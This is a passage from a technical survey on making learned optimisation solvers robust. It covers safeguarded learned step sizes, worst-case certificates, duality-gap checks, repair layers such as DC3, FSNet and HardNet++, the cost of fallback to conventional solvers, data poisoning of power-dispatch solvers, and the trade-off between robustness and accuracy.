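| Bins, 50×50 (loss) | 4.43 | 6.41 | 11.53 | 6.36 | 3.93 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku (% of cells correct) | 91 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 93 |
| Speed planning (loss) | 7,929 | 6.64 | 83.3 | 118 | 1,382 |

On every task, at least one cap beats the undefended network, possibly because a lower condition number stabilises the gradients during training. But the best cap varies from 2 to 200, and three of the four caps make the 50×50 network worse. The speed planning results also vary enormously between training runs, so a few very bad runs probably explain the undefended network's average loss of 7,929.

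A simpler remedy adds a small number η to each diagonal entry of A. This works only for square matrices without negative eigenvalues. If A has an eigenvalue of −η, adding η makes the matrix singular. On the 50×50 task, it gave a loss of 4.86, worse than with no defence.

Capping the condition number of A does not stop the inequality constraints Gx ≤ h from contradicting each other, as x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2 do. Wong and colleagues demonstrated an attack that searches for such contradictions, but only on a problem with two variables and two inequalities. The optimisation layer they used, from the qpth library, returned a wrong answer to a contradictory problem without warning, while the CVXPY package correctly reported that the problem had no solution.

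### Why learned steps can diverge

Unrolled solvers and other learned iterative methods usually return an answer, but it can be worse than their starting point. Gradient descent moves from xᵏ to xᵏ − αₖ∇f(xᵏ). With a constant step size α, classical theory guarantees convergence on every convex function whose curvature is at most L if α is below 2/L. In a learned method, the step sizes α₁ to α_K are instead trained to give the best average result after K steps on a set of training problems.

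For f(x) = qx²/2, which has curvature q, a step of size α multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − αq. Suppose q is either 1 or 4 in the training problems. A step of 1 followed by a step of ¼ solves both exactly. The first step is twice the classical limit for L = 4 and triples the distance when q = 4, but the second step removes the error. On a new problem with q = 10, the same two steps multiply the distance by (1 − 10)(1 − 2.5) = 13.5.

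A solver can diverge on a new problem even when the curvature is the same as in training. A function of many variables curves more steeply in some directions than in others. If the errors in the training problems lie mostly along flat directions, training favours long steps. If a new problem has an error along the steepest direction, each step of 3/L doubles that error, and after 30 steps it is about a billion times larger.

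In *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025) observed such a failure in sparse coding, which recovers a vector with few non-zero entries from noisy measurements. When they learned only the step sizes, nearly all the step sizes exceeded 2/L. When they then tripled the variance of the hidden vector's entries without changing the measurement matrix, the learned methods finished with an objective error at least 100 million times larger than at the start.

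### Reverting to a classical step

A safeguard can detect such failures while the method is running. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, combine the learned method with a classical update T, such as a gradient step with a safe step size. The residual ‖y − T(y)‖ is zero exactly when y is a solution, so it measures progress without requiring the solution. Each iteration works as follows:

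1. Compute the learned update y from the current point x.
2. Accept y if ‖y − T(y)‖ + β‖y − x‖ ≤ αμ, where α is slightly below 1, β is small and μ is a running average based on earlier accepted updates.
3. Otherwise, move to T(x) instead.
4. If the new residual is small enough, include it in μ.

Because μ averages over several updates, the residual may rise for a while. This matters because a good learned method may increase the residual before reducing it, as the steps 1 and ¼ do when q = 4.

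In the example with q = 10, the method starts at x = 1 and T is a gradient step of 0.05, which halves x. The first learned step moves to −9, and the safeguard doesn't prevent this because it always accepts the first update, which it uses to set μ. The second learned step would move to 13.5, where the residual is 6.75. This is above the threshold of about 4.5, so the method takes a classical step to −4.5 instead. Further classical steps keep halving the distance, which stops the divergence.

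Heaton and colleagues prove that the combined method converges to a solution of every convex problem that has one, however badly the learned part performs. The proof assumes that repeating T alone would converge on the same problem. A user therefore needs a classical step size that suits the new instance, since ¼ would be safe for q = 4 but would diverge for q = 10. The theorem doesn't limit the number of iterations, so it doesn't guarantee a good answer by a deadline.

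In tests on sparse coding and image denoising, the learned methods reduced computation at least tenfold on familiar data, and the safeguard never activated. On unfamiliar data, the learned methods diverged or performed worse than the classical method, while the safeguarded versions converged. The safeguard activated only at iterations 2, 7 and 12 in one sparse-coding test, and intermittently when a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise was applied to images with salt-and-pepper noise.

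Safeguards can also slow a method down on familiar problems. In Sambharya and colleagues' sparse-coding test, learned step sizes reached an error of 0.0001 in an average of 36 iterations without a safeguard and 50 with one. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022) gives a different reason to switch methods, which is that learned optimisers often do better at first but then stop improving, and a generic method overtakes them. It proposes another guard and proves convergence for smooth, strictly or strongly convex losses.

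### Requiring progress at every layer

Training can also discourage erratic steps in the first place. Ordinary training judges only the final output, so the intermediate layers can wander. Hadou and Ribeiro therefore add a requirement to each of their two networks, the one that finds the decision x and the one that updates the multipliers λ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x\mathcal L(x_k,\lambda)\|-a\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal L(x_{k-1},\lambda)\|\big]\le0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\|[g(x_l)]_+\|-b\,\|[g(x_{l-1})]_+\|\big]\le0,$$

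where 𝓛(x, λ) = f(x) + λᵀg(x) and [g]₊ keeps only the violated constraints. With a = b = ½, each layer of the first network must on average halve the gradient of 𝓛, and each layer of the second must on average halve the constraint violation. During training, a layer that misses its target gets more weight in the loss. Hadou and Ribeiro also add random noise to each layer's output, so that later layers learn to recover from unexpected inputs.

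After L layers of the second network, their bound on the average violation is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|[g(x_L)]_+\|\;\le\;(1-\delta)^L\,b^L\,V_0+\frac{1}{1-b}\Big(\zeta+\frac{\delta M}{1-\delta}\Big),$$

where V₀ is the average initial violation, M the largest possible violation, δ the probability that a layer misses its target, and ζ an allowance for small errors in meeting it. With b = ½ and 16 layers, the first term is less than V₀/65,000. If δ is 1% and ζ is zero, the second term is still 2% of M, and adding layers doesn't reduce it.

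This guarantee holds on average over the problem distribution, so the result for an individual instance can be much worse. The full analysis assumes a strongly convex objective, convex constraints, enough training data and networks that can represent a good solution.

Hadou and Ribeiro tested the method on quadratic programs with 1,000 variables and 812 constraints. The table gives averages over 100 test instances, including the average of each instance's largest violation. Violations are relative to the size of the limits. The conventional solver OSQP had to stop after the time the network took.

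| Method | Objective gap (%) | Mean violation (%) | Largest violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled, with layer requirements | 4.28 | 0.024 | 1.40 |
| Unrolled, without them | 3.30 | 0.553 | 11.97 |
| Direct predictor | 0.59 | 0.188 | 5.03 |
| OSQP | 0.39 | 0.059 | 2.49 |

The requirements cut the mean violation by a factor of 23 but slightly increased the objective gap. OSQP's violations were about twice as large as the constrained network's, but its gap was a tenth as large, so neither is clearly better at this size. The network has an advantage on larger problems. With 10,000 variables, it took 0.5 seconds, while OSQP took 8.1 seconds to reach the same accuracy, even though the network was trained only on problems with 1,000 variables.

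The second test allocates transmission power among 100 pairs of radios that interfere with each other. The requirements reduced the mean violation from 0.153 to 0.06. When Hadou and Ribeiro increased the number of pairs or the minimum data rate, violations rose, but more slowly than without the requirements. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because the problem is non-convex and they set a to 1.05, which allows the gradient to grow slightly at each layer. They also chose the unfamiliar problems by hand rather than searching for harmful ones.

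### Certifying a fixed number of steps

A user with a deadline needs a guarantee that holds for every instance after K steps. Sambharya and colleagues provide one for learned versions of gradient descent and related methods. They learn the step sizes and how much *momentum* to add at each step, meaning how far to continue in the direction of the previous move.

Their certificate comes from the *performance estimation problem*, which searches for the function on which an algorithm does worst, here among all convex functions with curvature at most L. The search reduces to a finite problem because the algorithm uses only a function's gradients at K points, and a finite list of inequalities determines whether any function in the class fits a given set of points, values and gradients. The result is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that standard software can solve. The program grows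 with K but not with the number of variables, unlike the mixed-integer programs that give exact bounds for feed-forward networks.

For quadratics in one variable, the distance remaining after the steps 1 and ¼ is |(1 − q)(1 − q/4)| times the original. This factor is at most 0.56 for every q between 1 and 4, so the two steps are safe on the whole range even though training included only its ends. If q can be as high as 10, the factor can reach 13.5.

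For a general smooth convex function, the program's optimal value γ gives the guarantee

$$f(x^K,\theta)-f(x^*(\theta),\theta)\;\le\;\gamma\,\|x^0-x^*(\theta)\|^2\qquad\text{for every }\theta\text{ in the stated set}.$$

Training then minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(w,\theta_i)+\lambda\,\max\{\gamma(w)-\gamma_{\text{target}},\,0\}^2,$$

where w holds the step sizes and momentum values, and the user chooses γ_target. The penalty only encourages the method to reach the target, but solving the program once more after training gives a valid γ for the final algorithm.

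Sambharya and colleagues trained on 10 instances per problem and tested on 1,000. Each cell in the table gives γ, followed by the average number of iterations needed to reach an error of 0.0001, or 0.001 for the quadcopter. After the learned steps run out, the methods continue with classical ones. The measure of error varies between problems, so γ is comparable only within a row.

| Problem | Classical method | Learned, no robustness penalty | Learned, with penalty |
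|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.011 / 484 | no bound / 31 | 0.219 / 101 |
| Sparse coding | 0.010 / 60 | no bound / 22 | 0.100 / 29 |
| Non-negative least squares | 3.06 / 45 | no bound / 18 | 0.692 / 36 |
| Quadcopter control | 0.071 / 3,532 | 2.15 / 26 | 0.099 / 19 |

In sparse coding, the certificate added seven iterations on problems like those in training. On problems with tripled variance, where the other learned methods diverged, the certified method's error after 30 steps was a sixth of the classical method's. For logistic regression, the certificate added more iterations, but with a looser target (γ = 0.772) the method needed only 39 iterations. The certified worst-case bound is often weaker than the classical one, by a factor of 10 for sparse coding and 20 for logistic regression.

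The set a certificate is stated for also matters. In sparse coding, the certificate covers every possible measurement because the matrix that determines the curvature is fixed. In logistic regression, the curvature depends on the data, and Sambharya and colleagues set L to the largest value among the 10 training instances, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new data set with higher curvature.

### Training for the worst distribution near the data

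The certificate guards against functions that may never occur in practice. Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, limit the worst case to distributions close to the training data:

$$\min_w\;\max_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(w)\big].$$

P̂_N is the set of N training problems, and the *Wasserstein distance* W is the smallest average change that turns one distribution into another. With 10 training problems and ε = 0.1, an adversary could change every problem by 0.1 or one problem by 1. The method measures these changes between runs of the algorithm, using the inner products and function values that appear in the performance estimation problem. Every altered run must still come from some function in the permitted class.

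As ε approaches zero, the method reduces to ordinary training for average performance, and for large ε it reduces to designing for the worst case. At each training step, it solves a convex program to find the worst distribution and differentiates the program's optimal value with respect to the step sizes.

Ranjan and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the choice of training problems, the best w for a large enough ε satisfies

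$$\text{true average loss}\;\le\;\min_w\big(\text{average training loss}\big)+C\varepsilon,$$

where C measures how quickly the loss changes with the run. The true average loss is also no higher than the best achievable worst-case loss. The theorem assumes independent training problems, convex functions with curvature at most L, a starting point within a known distance of the optimum, and an algorithm that combines gradients with fixed coefficients. It applies to the best possible w, whereas training may find only a local optimum. A separate bound holds for any w and extends to test distributions within ε of the training data, if their problems belong to the same class.

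The theorem is of little practical use for choosing ε. Ignoring logarithms, the main part of the required radius shrinks as N^(−1/q), where N is the number of training problems. For 10 gradient steps on a smooth function, q is 89, so halving that part would take about 6 × 10²⁶ times as many problems. Ranjan and colleagues chose ε by cross-validation instead, so the high-probability guarantee may not cover the algorithms they tested.

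Those tests covered three problems:

- *Logistic regression.* On familiar data, ordinary learning solved the most instances and the robust method came between it and worst-case design. The researchers then scaled up the features, which increases the curvature. Running more of the ordinary learned steps now made the results worse. The robust method solved every instance to a relative tolerance of 0.001, which worst-case design did not manage within the tested number of steps.
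- *Sparse coding.* With larger hidden signals, ordinary learning still solved many instances but appeared to diverge on a few. The robust method did not.
- *Image repair.* The methods learned to fill in missing pixels in photographs of faces, using 10 steps of an algorithm for linear programs. Ordinary and robust learning gave similar results on faces, but the robust method's reconstructions of unfamiliar colour photographs were clearer.

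The intermediate objective is useful because, in the logistic regression results, worst-case design was safe but too slow, and ordinary learning was fast but unreliable on the shifted data. However, the robust method is computationally demanding to train because the convex program grows quickly with the number of steps. It also learns only fixed coefficients, so it can't train a network that maps an instance directly to a solution. Ranjan and colleagues don't claim that their fixed schedules should replace methods that adapt their steps to each problem, such as line search, in general-purpose solvers.

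## Checking, repairing and replacing answers at inference

Robust training reduces bad answers but rarely eliminates them, so a user needs a way to detect them at run time. If an answer breaks a constraint, a repair step can try to move it to a feasible point, and if that fails, a conventional solver can solve the problem instead. In a minimisation problem, checking how close a feasible answer is to optimal also requires a lower bound on the optimal objective value.

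### Bounding the cost without solving the problem

A linear program comes with a second linear program, its *dual*, whose feasible solutions supply such bounds:

$$\min_x\{c^\top x : Ax\ge b\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_y\{b^\top y : A^\top y=c,\; y\ge 0\}.$$

For any feasible x and y, bᵀy ≤ (Ax)ᵀy = cᵀx. If a second network predicts a feasible y, the *duality gap* cᵀx − bᵀy is therefore an upper bound on how far the objective value of x exceeds the optimum. A poor prediction of y makes this bound loose, but the bound still holds.

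Suppose two generators must supply 100 megawatts. Generator A costs 10 per megawatt-hour and can produce up to 60 megawatts, while B costs 30 and can produce up to 80. The cheapest dispatch is 60 from A and 40 from B, which costs 1,800 an hour. The dual variable for the demand is a price λ, and for any λ the cost is at least

$$100\lambda-60\max\{\lambda-10,0\}-80\max\{\lambda-30,0\}.$$

Suppose one network proposes a dispatch of 55 and 45, which costs 1,900, and another predicts a price of λ = 28, which gives a lower bound of 1,720 on the optimal cost. The user then knows that the dispatch costs at most 10.5% more than the optimum. The true excess is 5.6%, and the user could have established that limit with a predicted price of 30.

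*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* applies this to grids of up to 9,241 buses. Its dual network predicts the price and one number per line, and simple formulas like the one above fill in the remaining dual variables so that the dual solution is always feasible. The method treats line limits as soft and adds a large penalty to the cost for any overload, so a "feasible" dispatch may overload a line. However, an avoidable overload would produce a large duality gap.

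For AC-OPF, which is non-convex, *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes networks that predict dual solutions of a convex relaxation, an easier problem whose optimal cost is never higher than that of AC-OPF. *PGLearn* (2025), a toolkit of OPF data, includes dual solutions for this purpose. The resulting lower bound on cost is still valid, but the gap between an answer's cost and the bound includes any gap between the relaxation's optimal cost and that of AC-OPF, so even an optimal answer can fail the check.

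Integer problems are harder still. Hu (2026), in *Post-Solve Robustness in Decision Engines*, points out that confirming that a known solution is still optimal after the data change can be hard, because it means ruling out any better integer solution. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction to get a tighter bound with a weaker guarantee. The method uses a set of solved instances to set limits that hold with a chosen probability. That probability applies to new instances drawn in the same way as the solved ones, so it gives no protection against an instance chosen to break the bound.

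### The price of falling back

The hybrid solver in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* returns the network's answer if the certified gap is within the user's tolerance and otherwise solves the instance conventionally. No answer can then exceed the tolerance, provided the conventional solver finds the true optimum. If a share q of instances needs repair and a share p goes to the solver, the expected time per instance is

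$$\mathbb{E}[T]=t_{\text{network}}+t_{\text{check}}+q\,t_{\text{repair}}+p\,t_{\text{solver}}.$$

The speed-up over using the solver alone is less than 1/p, however fast the network is.

On the 9,241-bus grid, the conventional solver took 711.2 seconds to solve 240,000 instances on 24 processors. The networks took 0.64 seconds, including repair and the cost calculation. With a tolerance of 1%, the better of two training methods made the hybrid 925 times faster than the solver, so the hybrid must have sent at most a few dozen instances of average difficulty to the solver. The next table uses the same timings to show how the hybrid's speed changes as it sends a larger share of instances to the solver, assuming that those instances take an average time to solve.

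| Share sent to the solver | Total time (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1,111 |
| 0.1% | 1.35 | 526 |
| 1% | 7.75 | 92 |
| 10% | 71.8 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 711.8 | 1.0 |

An adversary who controls one instance in a hundred can thus remove more than nine-tenths of the speed advantage without causing any bad answers. A user who relied on the usual fallback rate and kept one processor instead of 24 would wait almost three minutes for the same batch. The gradient attack by Chen and colleagues already searches for inputs with a large excess cost, but triggering the fallback is easier because an input that makes only the dual prediction poor is enough.

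A user can cause the same slowdown by tightening the tolerance. On a 1,354-bus grid, networks trained to bring every gap below 1% made the hybrid 1,783 times faster at that tolerance but only 1.9 times faster at 0.5%. Their training loss was max{gap − 1%, 0}, which is zero for any gap below 1%, so reducing the gap further does not lower the loss. Networks trained on the average gap made the hybrid 589 times faster at 1% and 168 times faster at 0.5%.

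Hu proposes reporting how far the data can change before the chosen solution fails, and keeping a few good alternatives ready in case it does. The *feasibility radius* of a solution is the largest r for which it stays feasible under every change in θ of size at most r. When minimising x subject to x ≥ θ², the answer x = 0.25 for θ = 0.4 has a radius of 0.1, since it stays feasible until θ exceeds 0.5. The optimal answer, 0.16, has a radius of zero. Optimal solutions usually lie on the boundary of some constraint, so a stored solution is useful as a fallback only if it satisfies the constraints with some margin.

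### Projection and gradient correction

Repair can avoid many fallbacks. The most direct method is projection, which replaces the network's answer x̂ with the nearest feasible point:

$$\tilde x=\arg\min_x\|x-\hat x\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x,\theta)\le0.$$

For some simple sets, a formula gives the projection, which is the nearest feasible point. In general, finding it means solving an optimisation problem with all the original constraints, which may take as long as solving the problem the network was meant to avoid. With non-convex constraints, the solver can also stop at a point that isn't the nearest or isn't feasible.

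The nearest feasible point can cost more than the optimum. If a network proposes 50 megawatts from A and 40 from B, total supply is 10 megawatts short. Projection adds 5 megawatts to each, for a total cost of 1,900. The economic-dispatch method uses a faster rule that moves every generator the same fraction of the way towards its upper limit. Here that fraction is 10/50, so A supplies 52 megawatts and B supplies 48, for a total cost of 1,960. Neither repair uses prices, so neither finds the cheapest dispatch, which costs 1,800. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that the optimality gap is poorly understood when a repair layer changes the network's output a lot.

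DC3, which Donti, Rolnick and Kolter published in 2021, avoids solving a projection problem. The network predicts only some of the variables, z, and the equality constraints determine the others, φ(z). Gradient steps then reduce the broken inequalities while the equalities continue to hold:

$$z\;\leftarrow\;z-\gamma\,\nabla_z\big\|\max\{g(z,\varphi(z),\theta),0\}\big\|^2.$$

Suppose the network sets A to 15 megawatts. Completion then sets B to 85 megawatts, which is 5 megawatts above its limit. With a step size γ of 0.1, each correction removes a fifth of the remaining excess, so about 0.5 megawatts of excess remain after ten corrections. With γ = 10⁻⁷, ten corrections remove only 0.00001 megawatts.

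Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, found that DC3's corrections were sensitive to the step size. On one class of convex problems, the default of 10⁻⁷ barely reduced the violations, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ reduced them substantially, and 10⁻² made the corrections diverge. On non-convex problems, the completion step sometimes diverged because it uses Newton's method to solve the equations.

### Feasibility-seeking steps

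FSNet, Nguyen and Donti's own method, treats all constraints together. Starting from the network's answer, it minimises the total squared violation

$$\phi(s)=\|h(s,\theta)\|^2+\big\|\max\{g(s,\theta),0\}\big\|^2,$$

where h(s, θ) = 0 are the equality constraints. This problem has no constraints of its own, so standard methods solve it quickly. The training loss is the cost of the repaired answer x̃ plus ρ/2 times ‖x̂ − x̃‖², which encourages the network to produce answers that need little repair.

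The convergence guarantee assumes that the gradient of φ changes at a rate of at most L and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, ‖∇φ(s)‖² ≥ 2μ(φ(s) − φ\*), where φ\* is the minimum. This means that the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum. If a feasible point exists, k gradient steps of size 1/L then give

$$\phi(s_k)\le\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Big)^k\phi(s_0).$$

Non-convex constraints can break the PL condition. For example, the constraints x² ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0.5 together allow only x ≤ −1. From a prediction of 0.8, small gradient steps converge to about 0.885, where moving left worsens the first violation by as much as it improves the second. This point violates both constraints, even though feasible points exist.

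Nguyen and Donti tested the method on problems with 100 variables. The table shows average results on 2,000 convex quadratic programs. Violations are totals over all constraints. The solver, OSQP, ran on a CPU, while the networks ran on a GPU.

| Method | Equality violation | Inequality violation | Excess cost (%) | Time, in parallel (s) | Time, one by one (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSQP | 0 | 0 | – | 3.8 | 140 |
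| Penalty only | 0.219 | 0.023 | −0.029 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| DC3 | 0 | 0.133 | −0.035 | 0.06 | 53 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 13.7 | 225 |
| FSNet | 0.00013 | 0.0000016 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 180 |

Projection was slower than solving the original problems. FSNet was about 30 times faster than OSQP when it solved all the instances in parallel, but slower when it solved them one by one, so on problems like these it would not help a grid operator who needs a single answer every five minutes. On harder problem classes, FSNet was faster in both settings. Its objective values on non-convex quadratic programs were on average 0.15% worse than the conventional solver's, and 8.9% worse on the worst instance.

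The network must train with the repair in place, because adding a repair only afterwards can produce answers that pass every feasibility check but have a high excess cost. In one experiment, Nguyen and Donti left the repair steps out of the gradient calculation. The answers were still almost perfectly feasible, but their average excess cost rose to 14%, 37% and 181% on three classes of convex problems. Including just the first ten steps brought it below 0.2% on all three.

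Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, use a different repair step. They write all constraints as limits b^l ≤ c(x) ≤ b^u on a list of functions c, let r(x) be the signed amounts by which x breaks them, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of c. Each iteration computes

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-J^\top(JJ^\top+\varepsilon I)^{-1}r(x_k).$$

With ε = 0, this step solves a linear approximation of the constraints while holding every satisfied constraint at its current value, which can prevent any progress towards a curved feasible region. A positive ε lets the values of the satisfied constraints change slightly and discourages long steps, for which the linear approximation would be inaccurate.

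Under smoothness and PL conditions like those for FSNet, Goertzen and colleagues prove that each step shrinks the violation by at least a fixed factor if ε exceeds L/2. This method also gets stuck in the trap at 0.885. They tested it on a wheeled robot that must drive around an obstacle, a problem with 50 variables and 80 constraints, using 500 repair iterations. The table covers 100 starting positions.

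| Method | Average excess cost (%) | Largest excess cost (%) | Largest violation of the motion equations | Largest violation of the obstacle limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 24.8 | 123 | 0.209 | 0.045 |
| DC3 | 13.6 | 122 | 0 | 0.066 |
| HardNet++ | 1.4 | 18 | 0.058 | 0.006 |

HardNet++ needed by far the least computation and came closest to satisfying the obstacle constraint, but the abstract's "without loss of optimality" is too generous, since the loss reached 18% in the worst case. The remaining violation of 0.058 also shows that convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee a feasible answer after 500 steps. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment anyway. The linear equations that link the robot's heading from one moment to the next make L at least 2, so ε would have to exceed 1, but the researchers used 0.3.

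The repeated steps can take longer than running the network itself. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) reduces the computation by leaving out some constraints, and an adjustable margin controls how many. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) instead repairs a controller's answers by solving a series of convex problems. Its convergence proof applies only if the network's answer is close to a suitable feasible point. The paper also bounds the extra cost of the repaired answer.

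### Repair in routing

*Masking* lets a routing network choose only valid stops, which guarantees a valid tour in simple problems. It fails when a choice that is valid now makes the rest of the tour impossible. Suppose stop A closes at noon and stop B at six. A vehicle that can reach either by eleven may visit B first without breaking any limit, but it then arrives at A too late. A reliable mask would have to check whether all the remaining stops can still be visited in some valid order. In the travelling salesman problem with time windows, that check is NP-hard.

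Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, describe a further difficulty. In a delivery problem that combines vehicle capacity, returns, route length and time windows, a strict mask is computable but excludes over 60% of the stops. The network then sees so few options during training that it learns poor routes. Their method, Construct-and-Refine, therefore allows invalid tours and repairs them:

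1. One part of the network builds several varied tours for each instance.
2. The method scores each tour by its length plus penalties for late arrivals and for the number of stops with violations, and keeps the best few.
3. A second part changes these tours in ten steps, for example by removing a stop and reinserting it elsewhere.
4. During training, if a repaired tour is better than the original, the first part learns to imitate it.

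Earlier learned improvement methods used about 5,000 steps. Construct-and-Refine can use only ten because its first part learns to build tours that are easy to repair. On problems with time windows, it ran six to eight times faster than the best earlier networks and produced more feasible answers and shorter tours. It also solved some instances for which LKH-3 found no feasible tour. A tour can still be invalid after the ten steps, but a user can easily detect this by adding up the travel times and send the instance to a slower method.

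### Keeping the best of several answers

A user can also run several solvers and keep the feasible answer with the lowest objective value. This answer can't be worse than the one from any single solver, and choosing it doesn't require a bound on the optimum, since the user only compares the answers' objective values.

In routing, a single network can produce several answers to the same problem. Rotating or reflecting a map leaves the best tour unchanged, but the network may build a different tour for each version. A square has eight such symmetries. Zhou and colleagues run each of their three collaboratively trained networks on all eight versions of every instance, then keep the shortest of the 24 or more tours.

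The symmetries alone gave little protection. With all eight versions, the ordinary network still had an average gap of 35.8% on attacked 100-stop instances. This is unsurprising, since rotating a difficult cluster of stops doesn't make it easier. Selection helps only when the candidates fail on different instances. Three solvers that each fail on 10% of instances will all fail together on 0.1% if their failures are independent, but on 10% if they fail on the same instances, in which case the second and third solvers add nothing.

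### Deploying on a narrower domain

A user can also train a network on a wide domain but use it only on a smaller domain within that one. This restriction sharply lowered the certified worst cases of Venzke and colleagues' DC-OPF networks.

Giraud and colleagues repeated the test for AC-OPF, using the networks they had trained with certified bounds in the loss. They certified these networks for loads from 60% + δ to 100% − δ of nominal, with δ rising from 0, which gives the full training domain, to 20 percentage points. The two designs behaved very differently:

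- For the power network, which predicts generator settings, nearly all certified violations fell almost to zero. The largest remainder was 5% of the original violation, for active power on the 300-bus grid.
- For the voltage network, which predicts the voltage at every bus, large certified violations persisted even on very small domains.

Giraud and colleagues attribute the difference to the formulas that convert voltages into power and line flows. These add further nonlinear steps, whose bounds stay loose even when the inputs hardly vary. The persistent violations may therefore come from the verifier's loose bounds rather than from the network. At δ = 20 points, every load is fixed at 80%, so the domain is a single instance. Running the network once on that instance would show whether it actually violates the constraints there, and by how much. The power network's certificates still don't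 cover line flows.

If the network is trusted on a smaller domain, more instances fall outside it and need another solver. Suppose each load varies uniformly between 60% and 100%, and the user trusts the network only between 68% and 92%. If all loads rise and fall together, 40% of instances go to the solver and the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 2.5. If 99 loads vary independently, the chance that all of them fall in the trusted range is 0.6⁹⁹, or about 10⁻²², so the solver handles practically every instance. Real loads fall between these two cases. A trusted region that follows the way loads usually move together would contain more instances than a box of the same width.

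### Poisoned training data

These protections matter most when the network is unreliable, and an attacker can make it unreliable by altering its training data. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) tested such an attack on three DC-OPF solvers for a 200-bus grid. The paper assumes the attacker knows the data and roughly how the network is built. The attack changes the demands in the training set by up to 75% of their original values, in the direction that most increases the prediction error.

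One solver used only penalties for broken constraints, another was DC3, and the third was LOOP-LC. LOOP-LC always produces a feasible dispatch because its network predicts a point in a simple box, and a gauge map converts every point in the box into a feasible dispatch. The distance in the table is the average from an answer to the nearest feasible point.

| Solver | Excess cost, clean → poisoned (%) | Distance from feasibility, clean → poisoned |
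|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 11.4 → 220 | 0.06 → 30.0 |
| DC3 | 1.7 → 277 | 0.10 → 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | 3.8 → 11.0 | 0 → 0 |

DC3 had the lowest cost on clean data and the highest after poisoning. Its repair steps didn't help, probably because a fixed number of small corrections can't make an answer feasible when it starts so far from the feasible region. LOOP-LC's answers stayed feasible because its gauge map depends on the constraints rather than on the training data, but its excess cost almost tripled.

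The experiment used only 200 samples and a crude attack. Agah and colleagues argue that operators would struggle to notice changes of 75% because most of the demand values in their data were very small. On a real grid, operators would probably notice a load that fell to a quarter of its usual value or nearly doubled. Smaller changes would be a more realistic test.

A feasibility check would have caught the failures of the penalty method and DC3, since their answers were far outside the limits. It would have accepted every answer from LOOP-LC, including the expensive ones, which only a bound on the cost could have exposed. A dual network trained on poisoned data would still give valid bounds, because their validity comes from the completion formulas. The bounds would be loose, so the hybrid solver would slow down instead of returning bad answers. None of this helps if the attacker alters the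 demand readings at run time, because the check and the conventional solver behind it would both use the false demands.

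## What robustness costs in nominal accuracy

Training for the worst inputs can make a network less accurate on ordinary ones, as image classifiers show. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, note that ordinary networks exceed 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while the method that won a 2018 robustness competition reached 89%. Researchers disagree about whether learned solvers must make a similar trade-off.

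### Why accuracy and robustness can coincide

Geisler and colleagues argue that combinatorial problems can avoid the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They point out that if it were unavoidable, nobody could hope for an accurate general-purpose neural solver. They compare the ordinary average loss, R, with R_adv, the average of the worst loss over each instance's perturbation set P(θ). For yes-or-no problems, they assume that every altered instance has one correct answer and that the loss is measured against it. They also assume that some available network answers all of these instances correctly, so the smallest possible loss is zero.

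A network that minimises R_adv is then right on every altered instance. It is also right on the ordinary ones, because P(θ) contains θ itself, so it minimises R as well. Any other network that minimises R must also be right on every instance that actually occurs. Each instance has only one correct answer, so the two networks agree on all of these instances.

When an attack changes the problem's parameter θ, the target answer must change with it, because otherwise training can reward mistakes. For example, the problem of minimising x subject to x ≥ θ² has the solution x = θ². If an attack changed θ but kept the old solution as the target, as attacks on image classifiers keep the old label, training would penalise a perfect predictor and favour a curve flatter than θ².

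Geisler and colleagues' own experiment mildly supports the argument. Fine-tuning NeuroSAT on attacked formulas slightly raised its accuracy on ordinary test formulas. Its accuracy on the training formulas fell from 89.0% to 88.8%, so the attacks seem to have slightly reduced its fit to the training data while improving generalisation.

### What networks of practical size do

Zhou and colleagues reply that the trade-off still appears in the networks people train in practice. Plain adversarial training more than doubled their single routing network's gap on ordinary 100-stop instances. This training measures each tour on the altered map, so it never rewards a wrong answer. But the other assumption, that the loss can reach zero, fails because no network of that size finds the best tour every time. When the smallest possible loss is above zero, R and R_adv can have different minimisers.

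The two positions are compatible. Geisler and colleagues prove that, if the available networks are expressive enough, one of them avoids the trade-off between robustness and nominal accuracy. The proof doesn't establish how large that network must be or whether gradient descent would find it. Zhou and colleagues show that particular networks, trained in a particular way, lost nominal accuracy. They chose their two attacks because plain adversarial training against them produces the trade-off, so their results don't show how common it is.

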